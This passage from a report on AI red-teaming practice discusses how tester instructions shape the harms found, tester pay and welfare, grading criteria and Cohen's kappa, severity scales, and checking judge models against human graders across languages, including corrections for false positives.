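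The most striking result compares the choice of harm with the choice of model. The researchers expressed both as changes in the odds of success, meaning the chance that an attack succeeds divided by the chance that it fails. Their statistical model estimated how much the logarithm of the odds typically varied between harms and between target models. The standard deviation was 0.214 for harms and 0.273 for models. Converting these back to odds gives

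e^0.214 ≈ 1.24 and e^0.273 ≈ 1.31

Changing the kind of harm thus shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. For an attack with a 17% chance of success, the first shift would raise that chance to about 20%, and the second to about 21%. Both estimates are rough because they rest on only three harms and five models. A wider range of models might have increased the second figure considerably.

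The researchers got similar patterns when an unnamed leading commercial model wrote or received the attacks. They did not test people, although all five originals were for human testers, and they relied on one judge model. An independent group could check whether the findings apply to people by randomly giving half its testers instructions with examples and half without. It should compare the range of harms they find as well as the number, because testers who see examples may copy them.

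Even without that experiment, the study indicates that testers mostly find the kinds of harm their instructions ask for, so a low count may mean only that nobody looked for that harm. Singapore's testers could not have shown that the four models were safe for suicidal users, because IMDA had asked them to look for stereotypes. A group should publish its instructions with its results. If the full text would help attackers, it can at least publish the harms covered, the definitions, and whether testers saw examples.

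### Pay, secrecy and distress

Pay ranges from token prizes for the winners of Singapore's 2026 exercise to roughly $100 an hour for GPT-4's expert testers. Gillespie and colleagues note that companies sometimes reward outside experts with free model use, job prospects or prestige instead of money. This favours people who can afford to work without pay, and may exclude the nurses and community workers whom a social harm test needs most.

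Paying testers by the hour is usually better than paying them for each failure they find. Testers paid per failure have a reason to repeat an easy attack or flag doubtful replies, and they earn nothing for spending three hours finding that a safeguard works, which is also useful evidence. Prizes make more sense for skilled attackers when a program can check the result.

Outsourcing can make working conditions worse. Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research warn that contractors overseas may have less job security and fewer legal protections than employees. Employees, however, may be unable to refuse a distressing assignment.

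Secrecy agreements have stopped content moderators, who review harmful posts for social media companies, from speaking publicly about their working conditions. Testers may need to keep attack details and unreleased products secret, but an agreement does not have to stop them from discussing their pay, hours or health. It should state that testers can discuss the work with a therapist and report a crime to the police.

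Testing can be distressing in two ways. Testers may read or see disturbing material all day, as content moderators do, and some moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Testers may also have to imagine being a child abuser or a terrorist to write convincing prompts. Gillespie and colleagues cite research suggesting that this can cause moral injury, the distress of violating one's own values.

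Automation reduces the second problem more than the first. The researchers who studied instructions used an AI model to write the attacks, but still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the results.

Organisers commonly give warnings, encourage breaks, monitor testers' moods and let people choose or refuse topics. These measures are cheap and sensible, but Gillespie and colleagues found little research on the psychological effects of red teaming, and they present no trial showing which measures protect testers. The best evidence they cite comes from content moderators, for whom support from colleagues, friends and family seems to matter a great deal. A group could therefore have testers work in pairs and pay for regular meetings to talk about the work.

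Access to a therapist is also worthwhile, but low demand does not prove that everyone is well. The DEF CON organisers called their event safe partly because nobody had used the therapists on call. Gillespie and colleagues point out that stigma or lack of awareness could also explain this. Testers who fear losing work may also hide their distress from an employer who monitors their moods. An anonymous survey by an outside researcher, before the project and a few months after it, would be more trustworthy and would start to fill the gap in the evidence.

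### Written criteria and two graders

IMDA found grading the hardest part of its 2024 exercise. Recruiting graders who knew each language and culture, training them and checking their work took a lot of resources, and some graders struggled to finish in time. If two people had each spent five minutes on every flagged reply, grading all 5,313 would have taken about 885 hours in total.

Written criteria help most with borderline cases. In one case from Singapore, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. The tester considered this biased, but IMDA notes that many people in India look for a partner from their own region. In other cases, testers made a model choose which of two groups was more likely to commit crimes. The model may have picked whichever group came first, which a grader could check by having someone repeat the question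 with the order reversed.

Graders also need local knowledge. One model explained a Thai idiom as an insult to stubborn older women, but Thai speakers often use it for someone clever or experienced. A grader reading an English translation would probably have missed the mistake.

At least two people should grade a sample of the replies independently, without knowing which model wrote them. The percentage of replies they agree on can be misleading when harm is rare. Suppose each grader marks 20 of 1,000 replies as harmful, but only ten of these are the same. They also agree that 970 replies are harmless, so they agree on 98% of all replies, even though they disagree about half of the replies each marked as harmful.

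Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If both graders marked 2% of replies at random, they would agree on 0.02² + 0.98², or 96.08%, of them. Their actual agreement was 98%, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.49, the graders should discuss their disagreements, rewrite the criteria and grade a fresh sample. They should keep their original grades, because a list of agreed answers would hide how uncertain the judgements were.

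### Severity as well as counts

Some of Singapore's graders disliked having to call every reply either harmful or harmless, and thought a sliding scale might work better. A scale also stops a large number of minor faults from hiding a few dangerous ones. The following example uses invented results from 500 conversations about dieting with each of two chatbots:

| Severity | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
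|---|---|---|
| Encourages an unhealthy attitude to food | 38 | 10 |
| Gives specific advice likely to make a child ill | 2 | 4 |
| Gives specific advice that could kill a child | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 17 |

Chatbot A fails more than twice as often, but most parents would probably prefer it to chatbot B. An average score might not show this either, so a group should publish the count at each level. It should also send the company the most severe cases in a flaw report as soon as it finds them.

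Clinicians or other specialists should define each level before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, graders may become harsher or more lenient as they get used to the material. Graders also need a separate label for replies that make no sense or are in the wrong language. Vij and colleagues added a "not applicable" label during their exercise because such replies were neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful.

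### Checking a judge model against people

A judge model can grade far more replies than people can, but its accuracy may vary by language. In the joint government test, the judge and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, they disagreed on no more than 5%. The Japanese disagreement rate exceeds the 10% to 15% gap between English and the other languages, so the judge alone could not have reliably shown whether safeguards were weaker in Japanese.

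The two disagreed most often about replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. The judge tended to accept these replies. Evaluators could instruct a judge to ignore warnings and grade only the information that follows, but people would have to check that this worked in each language. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a later joint test of agents in English and eight other languages, which used two judge models and still had people check both. Using two judges helps find doubtful cases, but both may make the same mistakes.

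Two studies of Indian and other South Asian languages show how much the labels affect agreement between an AI judge and human graders. For *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual graders checked 3,000 replies that GPT-4o had labelled as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. The average kappa between GPT-4o and the graders was 0.64. For *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which also asked for a simple choice between safe and unsafe, kappa was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. The second judge may have been better, but its task was also easier. Neither result shows that the same judge would be reliable for a different harm or in Khmer.

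*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a checklist for such comparisons. The checklist covers whether researchers had people check at least some replies in every language, how they chose those people, and whether they allowed for reasonable disagreement between them.

The sample also has to contain enough harmful replies. If 1% of replies are harmful, a random sample of 300 will contain about three, which is too few to show how reliably the judge catches them. The group should add replies already known to be harmful, then measure separately the share of harmful replies the judge catches and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags.

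### When false positives double the rate

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 replies in Telugu, of which 100, or 1%, are harmful. The judge correctly flags 90 of the 100 harmful replies and wrongly flags 110 of the 9,900 harmless ones, or about 1.1%. It flags 200 replies in total, so the apparent rate of harmful replies is 2%, twice the true rate, although the judge graded 98.8% of the replies correctly.

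Suppose the chatbot is just as harmful in English, but the judge wrongly flags only ten harmless English replies. It then flags 100 replies in total, an apparent rate of 1%. A group that trusted the judge would report that the chatbot was twice as dangerous in Telugu as in English, when only the judge's errors differed.

If the group knows both of the judge's error rates, it can correct the estimate:

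true rate = (apparent rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of harm caught − false-positive rate)

For Telugu, this gives (0.02 − 0.0111) ÷ (0.9 − 0.0111), or 1%. But the correction is reliable only if the false-positive rate is measured precisely. If the group had checked only 300 harmless replies, it would expect three or four errors and could easily see one or seven. The corrected rate would be about 1.9% with one error and below zero with seven.

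For a rare harm, it is safer for people to read everything the judge flags. Reading 200 Telugu replies at five minutes each would take about 17 hours and would remove all 110 false alarms if the readers made no mistakes. The group would then have 90 confirmed cases but would not know how many the judge had missed. If people read a random 300 of the 9,800 unflagged replies and found no harmful ones, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 98 missed cases. The group should therefore report a minimum of 90 harmful replies in 10,000 and a plausible maximum of about 190.
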